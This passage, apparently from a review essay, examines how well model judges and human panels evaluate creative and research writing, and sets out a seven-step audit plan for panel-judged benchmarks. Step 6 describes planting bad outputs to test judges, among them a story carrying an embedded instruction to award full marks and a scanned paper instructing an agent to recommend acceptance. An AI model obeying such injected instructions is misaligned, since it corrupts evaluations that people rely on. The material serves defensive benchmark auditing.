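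Formulas that measure text directly did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is absent from existing web text, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the readers' creativity scores. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had weak negative correlations with almost all the readers' ratings, so readers don't seem to reward a story simply for being hard to predict.

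This study used one open model as the judge and one source of stories, and the judge is older than the models that wrote the AI stories. The comparison between human and AI stories is also flawed because they were written for different prompts and a language model had translated the human stories into Italian. Readers could choose between English and Italian versions, and most were native Italian speakers. Anyone who read the human stories in Italian was partly rating the translation.

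### Human work that the judge undervalues

Researchers often describe a judge's preference for AI text as self-preference, which can mean that the judge favours its own writing or that it favours text by language models in general. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, Llama was the judge but wrote none of the stories, so any bias it had towards AI text was a preference for language models' writing in general.

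*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of this general preference. In the study, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared pairs of anonymous literature review drafts on topics they knew, and chose the better starting point for a researcher. The drafts came from human authors and nine AI systems. A prompted judge, Qwen3 235B, then compared a sample of 500 of these pairs. The table gives the rankings from each set of verdicts.

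| Source of the draft | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

The model judge ranked the experts' favourite eighth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings, but their published ratings give 0.64. Leaving out the human drafts and ranking only the nine AI systems raises the correlation to 0.97. This judge would therefore be a good substitute for the experts for comparing AI systems, but a very bad one for deciding whether any of those systems writes as well as a person.

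The judge showed little sign of favouring its own work in particular. Among the nine AI systems, it ranked its own drafts and those of Qwen Deep Research one place higher than the experts did, a difference that could easily be chance.

Adding a second AI judge would not have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen on 74.7% of verdicts about overall usefulness, while Qwen agreed with the experts on 60.6%. The 60.6% includes half credit whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts, which pulls it towards 50%. Two experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time, so the experts' preference was not just noise.

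Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by adding examples to its instructions. For each new pair, they included the experts' earlier comparisons on similar topics or with similar structures, along with suggestions for future research from human-written drafts. By their measure, this raised the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.79, and expert-based examples worked better than random ones. The judge already ranked the AI systems almost as the experts did, so much of the gain probably came from ranking the human drafts higher. A benchmark that contains only AI work might benefit less.

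### Research ideas that judges rarely reject

The largest of these studies concerns scientific hypotheses, which also have no answer key when proposed. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave scientists hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue it. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

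None of the three prompted judges correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any quality. The judges placed almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

A correlation of 0.35 is low, but each scientist rated a custom set of hypotheses, so the judges were predicting one person's opinion instead of a panel's average. If one scientist's reliability were 0.3, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.55. We can't determine the actual limit from this study, because that would require several scientists to rate the same hypotheses.

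The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. This fits the pattern in literature reviews, but it is weaker evidence of bias here because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses. Without expert ratings of the human ones, we can't show that the judges were wrong.

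Training helped, as it had with stories. Bao and colleagues turned each scientist's ratings into pairwise preferences and trained a reward model on them. In biology, the model chose the same hypothesis as the scientist in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model scored 49%, 53% and 55% across all fields. Prompted judges scored between 53% and 61% when they compared two hypotheses directly, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

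Bao and colleagues say that their reward model exceeds the 61% agreement they estimate between human reviewers. That figure comes from a different task, in which conference reviewers scored whole papers. Different people reviewed different papers, so a strict reviewer could make a good paper look worse than a weak one. In the reward model's test, a single scientist rated both items in each pair, so the scientist's strictness affected both ratings equally. The model may still predict preferences well, but this comparison doesn't show that it agrees with scientists more than they agree with one another.

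A reward model also preserves the taste of the people who trained it. Bao and colleagues warn that theirs will need recalibration as fields change. In fiction, too, a twist that impressed readers in the training data may become a cliché once models have learned to use it.

### How the rating scale changes the match

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of scoring scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six model judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could give fractions on all three, so the shorter scales did not force them to be less precise. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, with separate figures for two of the six benchmarks that supplied the items, MT-Bench and SummEval (a set of summaries).

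| Scale | All 150 items | MT-Bench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.463 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.567 |

Li and colleagues recommend the scale from 0 to 5, which gave the best match overall, though 0 to 10 was best on MT-Bench. Each of the six benchmarks contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and none of the benchmarks is mainly about creative writing. A designer would do better to test a few scales on the benchmark's own outputs than to assume 0 to 5 will work best.

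The difference between the columns is larger than the difference between the scales. Agreement looks high across all 150 items partly because they include tasks such as detecting toxic language, where the items differ greatly and people and models mostly agree on the answer. Pooling different tasks can therefore produce a high figure even if agreement on open-ended work is mediocre. Anyone who wants to use a model to judge stories should ask for its results on stories alone.

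The six models also disagreed with one another more than the people did on MT-Bench. On the 0 to 5 scale, the reliability of the average score was 0.899 for the twelve people and 0.632 for the six models. The Spearman-Brown formula, which corrects for panel size, gives about 0.43 for one person and 0.22 for one model. In the literature-review study, by contrast, the two judges agreed with each other more than one of them agreed with the experts. These results differ, so we can't assume that model judges share a taste.

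### The right order with the wrong scores

A judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores and still misrepresent their opinions. Suppose readers give three stories average scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4.6, 4.8 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the judge gives an excellent score to a story that readers disliked. The version of the intraclass correlation that Li and colleagues used penalises this error. On SummEval, they found a fairly high ordinary correlation but a much lower intraclass correlation.

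A model can stand in for the panel on a leaderboard if it ranks the stories in the same order, even if its scores are too high. If the benchmark passes every story that scores at least 7 out of 10, the model's scores must also be close to the panel's, because a generous model would pass almost every story.

If the judge's error is consistent, a simple adjustment can remove it. In the example, multiplying the judge's scores by 5 and subtracting 21 recovers the readers' scores exactly. The adjustment also magnifies noise, so a random error of 0.1 in the judge's score becomes 0.5. No adjustment can help if the judge gives every story a 5, or if it adds a bonus to AI stories but not to human ones. With such a bonus, the judge could rank the stories perfectly within each group and still get the comparison between the groups wrong.

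Comparing a judge with a panel's average can also make the judge look better than it is relative to a human reader. Suppose two readers' scores have a correlation of 0.3, and a judge has a correlation of 0.6 with the opinion of readers in general. The judge's correlation with the average of five readers would be about 0.50, which seems much better than 0.3. But an average contains less noise than one person's scores, so the judge should be compared with a sixth reader, whose correlation with the same average would be about 0.45, only slightly below the judge's.

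Even a judge that predicts every average exactly leaves out how much readers disagree. It would give both of the earlier lighthouse stories a 6, although only one divided its readers.

### What studies with high agreement ask the judge to do

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report that their model judge agreed with people 89.86% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.63%). The judge was labeling each story's genre, tone (humorous, somber or neutral) and dominant style (description, action or dialogue), not rating its quality. Two readers can agree on all three labels and still disagree about whether the story is good.

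The same study shows that accurate labels can still predict readers' opinions poorly. To train a model to write more varied stories, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos built a diversity score from the labels and a measure of how often names recur. They then had people rate sets of five stories from three models, including their own, DivLM.

| Model | Automatic diversity score (0 to 1) | Human diversity rating (1 to 5) | Human quality rating (1 to 5) |
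|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.380 | 2.823 | 4.006 |
| DDPO | 0.638 | 2.950 | 1.794 |
| DivLM | 0.705 | 3.872 | 4.017 |

Both measures rank the three models in the same order. But DDPO's automatic score is close to DivLM's, whereas people thought DDPO was hardly more diverse than DQO. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete in the automatic evaluation. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may be reluctant to call a set of stories diverse if the stories are bad.

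Agreement can also be high because most of the questions in a grading rubric have clear answers. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish creative qualities, such as beauty, from faults that a model judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and missing information. Their rubrics cover both, and they checked the rubrics for consistency with human judgment. Suppose a rubric has eight questions about required content and two about taste. If the judge agrees with people on 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second, overall agreement is 88%, a figure that doesn't show how poorly the judge predicts people's taste.

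The order in which the experts and the judge give their verdicts also matters. Suppose experts have a firm opinion on 60% of pairs, and the judge matches it 85% of the time. The other 40% are close calls. If the experts decide first, the judge will match them on about half of the close calls, for an overall agreement of 71%. If the experts instead see the judge's verdict and say whether it is acceptable, they might accept 95% of the close calls, which raises agreement to 89%. Both figures are accurate, but the second counts verdicts that experts find acceptable, including some they would not have reached themselves. Acceptance is enough for some purposes, but it is poor evidence that the judge can replace a panel whose job is to choose between good stories.

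The choice of judge can also affect conclusions about how quickly AI is improving. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without extended reasoning. For one model, Qwen3 30B, reasoning raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 24.6 to 73.9, but raised the score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, only from 78.2 to 79.1. They attribute the small gain to a lack of checking and revision in the models' reasoning about writing. They may be right, since training the models to revise did raise their scores. But a model judges the texts against WritingBench's criteria, and if that judge tends to give competent writing similar marks, a large improvement in the writing could also appear as a gain of less than one point. To tell these explanations apart, readers would have to compare texts from the two versions directly, without knowing which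 version wrote which.

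## Auditing a panel-judged benchmark step by step

An auditor should first look for faults that can be found without human readers. The plan below starts there, then tests the panel, the audit itself and any model judge. Its parts come from separate studies, none of which ran all seven steps, and several parts still need to be tested on creative work.

| Step | Precedent | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
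| 1. Check the materials | Audits of coding, science and agent benchmarks | An audit rubric with no clauses that depend on taste |
| 2. Repeat the judging | Two panels on the same short stories | A limit, set in advance, on how far results may differ |
| 3. Plant differences and faults | Altered factual claims, legal answers at set quality levels | Faults planted in creative tasks to measure the audit |
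| 4. Change what should not matter | Order and length tests on chatbot and legal answers | Random assignment of readers to versions of a story |
| 5. Test the model judge | Replacement tests on text, images, audio and video | Cheap screening before the test against people |
| 6. Try to win with bad outputs | Attacks on rubrics that models apply | The same attacks on a human panel |
| 7. Publish the votes | Recommendations and software | Intervals that allow for several votes on one prompt |

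### Step 1: check the materials

The auditor collects the prompts, any files, the instructions the readers received, the raw votes and the code that turns votes into scores. A language model can do most of the reading. Tu and colleagues audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, and a story prompt usually has fewer files to compare than a bioinformatics task.

The original audit rubric relies on a prediction of whose work would pass, which for stories means predicting the panel's taste. A narrower rule avoids this: every finding must cite two records that conflict, or a number that comes out differently when someone recalculates it. "The prompt allows 2,000 words but the readers' instructions say 1,000" would then be a finding, while "the prompt is vague" would not. For the lighthouse benchmark, the auditor would check:

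- whether the readers' instructions enforce anything that the prompt leaves out;
- whether readers saw the complete text, with no sign of which model wrote it;
- whether the raw votes reproduce the published scores;
- whether any votes are missing, duplicated or off the scale, and whether any reader gave every story the same mark;
- whether the prompts and winning stories were online before the tested models finished training.

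An auditor should use a program for any check that someone can write as a rule. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that do tasks such as sorting email and editing video. Its programs found 27 safety violations in the work of five models. A model judge that read the transcripts missed 12 of them, and it missed the same 12 when it also had the complete activity logs. People who reviewed those 12 cases without knowing which system had flagged them agreed with the programs every time.

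If the benchmark has a grading rubric, people should review that too. Two auditors in the Claw-Eval study read the rubrics for 180 tasks and checked whether each one measured the intended ability, covered the main conditions for success, and relied on evidence the grader could see. They found problems with 10 tasks on the first check, 7 on the second and 5 on the third.

These three questions make a good template, but a review of fiction would probably be harder. Even Claw-Eval's open-ended criteria have a stored reference. In one task, the agent draws a floor plan from a video, and the reference lists nine objects the plan should show. Nobody can write a similar list of conditions for a successful story.

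Finding even one miscredited vote is a reason to recheck them all, because a fault in the vote-handling code may affect every score, while a fault in one prompt affects only one task. A clean result means that the records are in order, but the readers may still have judged carelessly or have tastes that few other people share.

### Step 2: repeat the judging with a second panel

The auditor can recruit new readers from the same population, give them the same outputs and instructions, and compare their judgments with the original panel's. Two panels will differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would be worrying.

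Take a benchmark that reports how often readers prefer model A's stories to model B's. If the true win rate is 50% and every vote is independent, the number of votes needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

Votes on the same prompt are not independent, however. If A happened to write an unusually good story for one prompt, all five people who read it are more likely to vote for A. With m votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

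1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the benchmark needs about 845 votes on 169 prompts. The table compares this with other designs that give the same interval.

| Votes per prompt | Total votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 845 | 169 |
| 25 | 3,150 | 126 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it with an estimate. If the correlation is 0.5, an audit with five votes per prompt would need about 1,150 votes on 231 prompts. Halving the interval to 2.5 points takes four times as many votes.

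The calculation also assumes that no reader casts a large share of the votes. If each reader judges five prompts, 845 votes require 169 readers. If the same five people judged all 169 prompts, their tastes would affect every result, and the interval would describe those five people rather than readers in general.

If each panel's result has an interval of ±5 points, the difference between them has an interval of about ±7 points. Panel results of 54% and 48% for A are therefore consistent, but 58% and 46% would be a warning. For a leaderboard with many models, the auditor can repeatedly split the first panel's readers into two random halves and check how well the halves' rankings agree. The two full panels should agree at least as well as the halves usually do, because each half has fewer votes.

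Agreement between panels from the same population doesn't show that another population would agree, and the two short-story panels reached opposite verdicts. A benchmark meant to reflect the judgments of both editors and the general public needs a panel of each.

### Step 3: plant known differences and known faults

Calculating an audit's recall and false-alarm rate requires knowing which tasks are faulty. Wang and colleagues point out that the people best able to identify the faults are usually the benchmark's creators, who may have overlooked them. Adding faults on purpose avoids this problem.

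To test the audit from step 1, have two people check 80 tasks by hand and fix any faults they find. Then choose 40 at random and damage each in one way. For instance, put a length limit in the readers' instructions but not in the prompt, remove a file that the prompt mentions, or swap the votes for two stories. An auditor who doesn't know which tasks are damaged then examines all 80. A planted fault counts as found only if the auditor names it.

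Suppose the audit names 34 of the 40 planted faults but also flags 22 of the 40 undamaged tasks. Its recall is 85% and its false-alarm rate is 55%. Acting only on major findings might lower these rates to 70% (28 faults) and 15% (6 false alarms). The 55-point gap between them has a 95% interval of about 37 to 73 points, so the audit clearly separates damaged tasks from sound ones at this stricter setting. This gives it a useful operating point, which Wang and colleagues did not expect their own rubric to have on creative work. If 10% of the benchmark's real tasks have faults of these kinds, about a third of the major findings will be correct.

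These rates apply only to the kinds of fault planted in the test. Real faults may be subtler, and a model may more easily detect faults that a similar model invented. Copying faults from the correction history of real benchmarks would make the test more realistic. Someone should also check the flags on undamaged tasks, because the two people who repaired those tasks may have missed something. If no setting gives a recall higher than its false-alarm rate, the auditor should discard the audit's findings.

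The same idea can test the panel. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists to verify claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences the researchers had altered to introduce an error. The specialists knew the tests existed and that their full payment depended on passing, but they got only 60.8% of the tests right.

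That figure depends on the mix of claims. In the published test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contain a planted error, so someone who rejected all of them would score about 84%. Anyone who uses hidden tests should therefore report separately how many altered items people caught and how many sound items they rejected.

For stories, a hidden test could pair an original with a copy that has its middle paragraphs out of order or an ending from another story. Someone who guesses on ten such pairs has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so a reader who scores much lower than eight was probably not paying attention. If many readers fail, the cause may be the instructions or the voting page.

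Passing this test shows that readers notice gross damage, but not that they can tell a good story from a very good one. The three quality levels of legal answers were a subtler test, but when the differences are subtle, the intended winner may not be better.

### Step 4: change what should not matter

An auditor can test whether presentation affects the votes by showing the same outputs in a different order, with different formatting or at a different length. A model judge can evaluate both versions of each pair, but a person who has already read a story can't read it afresh, so the auditor should randomly assign each reader one version.

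An order test could show A first to 200 readers and B first to another 200, with one vote per reader. If A wins 58% of the votes in the first group and 44% in the second, the difference is 14 points, plus or minus about 10, so the order almost certainly influenced the votes. A test of this size could easily miss an effect smaller than 10 points.

A model judge will change some verdicts even when the input stays the same, so the auditor needs a baseline. Suppose 8% of verdicts change when the judge repeats the same comparison. If 10% change when the auditor reverses the order, order has little effect, but if 25% change, it matters a great deal.

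Sometimes different models write the same thing, which gives the auditor a baseline. *GrandJury* (Cho, 2025) collected 149 responses from 31 models to the request "tell me a joke". In the published sample, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 30B told the same scarecrow joke, word for word. If votes consistently favoured one of them, the cause would have to be something other than the text, such as a visible model name.

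The effect of length is harder to interpret than the effect of order. As with the lengthened legal answers, a longer story may also have more substance, such as better-developed characters. This test can show that length or formatting influences votes, but the benchmark's designers have to decide whether it should.

### Step 5: test any model judge as a replacement for a panel member

This step is needed only if AI judges cast some or all of the votes. It begins with a cheap screening that needs no human votes. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) proposed a series of checks in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and tried most of them on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing, duplicated and constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, checked whether judges favoured models from their own family, and tested whether the choice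 of coach depended on the judge.

The screening revealed that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge reported false statements that no other judge noticed. Two of the local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of seven measures. But the test was lenient, because a local judge passes unless the data show a difference, and a smaller study is less likely to detect one. Since judges can agree and still be wrong, DeShong and colleagues propose a final comparison with human experts, but they did not carry it out.

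Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the burden of proof on the judge. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It sets aside one person's votes and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people. On each item, whoever matches better gets a point, and both get one if they match equally well. The judge beats that person if

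share of items with a point for the judge > share with a point for the person − ε,

by a statistically significant margin. The test then repeats this for every other person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

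The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose three readers are each compared with the judge on 100 items, and each comparison gives 60 ties, 18 items where the judge matches better and 22 where the reader does. The judge then matches at least as well as the reader on 78% of items, and the reader at least as well as the judge on 82%. After correction for the three comparisons, the judge passes with an ε of 0.2 and fails with 0.15. Experts are given a larger ε because they are expensive, but the larger ε also makes them easier to replace than crowd workers. The auditor should fix ε before seeing the data and also publish the result for smaller values.

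In Calderon and colleagues' main experiment, none of the six 2024 models tested passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen person 77% of the time, but ties count in favor of both the model and the person, which inflates both their figures.

This test follows each person across many items, so it doesn't suit a panel of hundreds of readers who cast a few votes each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by testing the panel as a whole. For each item, it takes three human votes and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, before and after the replacement, and repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the items.

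By default, alpha may fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.40, the disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by up to 0.06. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within the allowance. About 100 items are often enough.

A pass means little when the human voters hardly agree with each other. Replacing one of three voters with a random judge leaves only one pair who agree more often than chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If the human alpha was 0.40, it falls by about 0.27, and the judge clearly fails. But if it was 0.10, it falls by only 0.07, which is within the allowance of 0.09. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges started to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs did not reach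 that level.

Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairs with the default instructions and in 47% with each judge's best instructions. The dataset mattered more than the judge. On one set of restaurant reviews, every judge passed, while on four other datasets none did.

A judge can also match the panel as a whole but fail to match a group within it. Four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the people who had rated a set of conversations for safety. Only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three all failed among Latinx raters. An auditor could run the same check on a creative benchmark with readers of different genres, provided each item has at least three votes from each group.

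Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the readers, because the readers' votes are the standard. The result also applies only to outputs similar to those tested. A judge tested on AI-written stories may still undervalue human-written ones, as the judge of literature reviews did.

The last step is to rerun the benchmark with another judge and see whether the ranking changes. Ye and colleagues did this for conversations in which one model both played the user and graded the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 came first whether Claude, Gemini or GPT filled these roles, but second place went to Gemini 3.1 Pro when Claude or Gemini filled them and to GPT-5.4 when GPT did. With only 38 tasks, Claude's 2.6-point lead in two of the three rankings amounted to a single task.

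### Step 6: try to earn high scores with bad outputs

An auditor can write outputs that are bad for reasons nobody would dispute, mix them with genuine ones, and see how they score. Examples include a story that ignores the prompt, a famous story with the names changed, and a dull story padded to twice its length. If a model does the judging, the auditor can add a story that contains an instruction to award full marks. One Claw-Eval task uses a similar trick, in which an agent reviews a scanned paper that contains an instruction to recommend acceptance.

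The Verified Fool Rate measures such attacks on written rubrics and uses a model to classify which successes were exploits. In this audit the outputs are deliberately bad, so the auditor only needs to count how many reach the pass mark or beat a typical genuine story. Even one success deserves attention if a developer could easily produce the same effect on every prompt, which makes padding a greater threat than a forgery that took a week to write.

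If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, and a more inventive attacker might do better. Developers who train a model against the benchmark, or against a judge like the one it uses, will in effect try far more than 50 attacks, so the auditor should repeat this step when new models come out.

Human readers learn as they judge, so after three padded stories they may start to look for padding and mark down genuine long stories. Each reader should therefore see only one or two bad outputs, and the benchmark should exclude those readers' votes from its scores.

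### Step 7: publish the votes, the panel's make-up and the intervals

Benchmark developers should release every vote with the time, the output, its position on the page, the exact question and a code identifying the reader. Cho's GrandJury, a proposed system for recording judgments of AI outputs, stores most of this information and makes the question public. Its only demonstration is the collection of jokes, for which Cho reports no votes.

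Calderon and colleagues recommend describing the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, along with how well they agreed. On a small panel, age, occupation and location together might identify someone, so broad categories are safer. The intervals should account for several votes on the same prompt, as in step 2. One way to do this is to resample prompts, keeping each prompt's votes together.

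Anyone with the individual votes can remove each reader in turn and see whether the leading model changes. If it does, the benchmark depends too heavily on one person. The votes also show which outputs divided the panel, though the threshold for flagging them needs care. GrandJury flags an output when the variance of its votes, scored from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold, which Cho gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.05 in another. The variance of such votes can never exceed 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing, while 0.05 would flag an output that 17 of 18 readers accepted.

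Publication doesn't make the votes any better, but it lets other people repeat much of the audit and disagree with its conclusions.

### Should a challenge change the verdicts?

Maintainers need a way to handle the objections that a published benchmark will attract. Huang and colleagues propose audit-then-score. When a model disagrees with a recorded label, it submits its own label with evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasoning behind the current label and accepts the label with the stronger support. The model receives its score only after the benchmark has moved to a new version.

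The researchers tested this with the specialists who had scored 60.8% on the hidden claims. Over three rounds of auditing increasingly capable AI agents, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. The first round of unaided checking took 65.5% of their total time, so the later improvement took comparatively little time.

The specialists were more likely to adopt an agent's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In the first audit round, they adopted the agent's answer in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right. When the specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the agent changed the specialist's mind about one time in six. An agent misled them on only 2.8% of the hidden claims, but that percentage is out of all the hidden claims, including many on which the agent was right.

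This process works because a factual claim can be wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, and a source can show that it is. Some objections to a creative benchmark can also be checked against evidence. For example, if a developer reports that readers saw a story without its last page, the maintainers can verify the problem and discard those votes.

An objection that readers chose the worse story is different, because a persuasive essay about the story's symbolism might change a reader's mind without showing that the first vote was a mistake. Letting such an essay sway the judges would also break consensual assessment's rule that they work independently. And a model that could win such arguments would raise its score by being persuasive. Huang and colleagues recognise a milder version of this risk, that repeated revisions may gradually fit the benchmark to the habits of the models that challenge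 it. They schedule a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

For questions of taste, the best response to an objection is to collect more votes from new readers who don't know about the objection. The maintainers can add these to the old votes and publish the result as a new version.

Cho goes further and gives older votes less weight. When new votes arrive, GrandJury calculates

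new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × average of the new votes, where α = e^(−λ × time since the last votes).

With λ at 0.1 per day, a score of 0.72 and an average new vote of 0.77 three days later give a score of about 0.73. Giving older votes less weight makes sense because tastes change, but the formula ignores the number of votes. After 30 days without votes, α is only 0.05, so a single new vote would count for 95% of the score even if the old score came from a thousand people. If each vote instead lost weight according to its own age, the new vote would count for about 2%.

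New votes can also create a bias if the maintainers collect them only where someone has complained. Imagine two equally good models that each win 50 of 100 comparisons. The developer of one objects to all 50 losses, and new panels' verdicts replace the old ones. About half of those losses will become wins by chance, and the model's win rate will rise from 50% to about 75% although its stories are no better. The maintainers can prevent this by collecting as many new votes on the comparisons that the model won.
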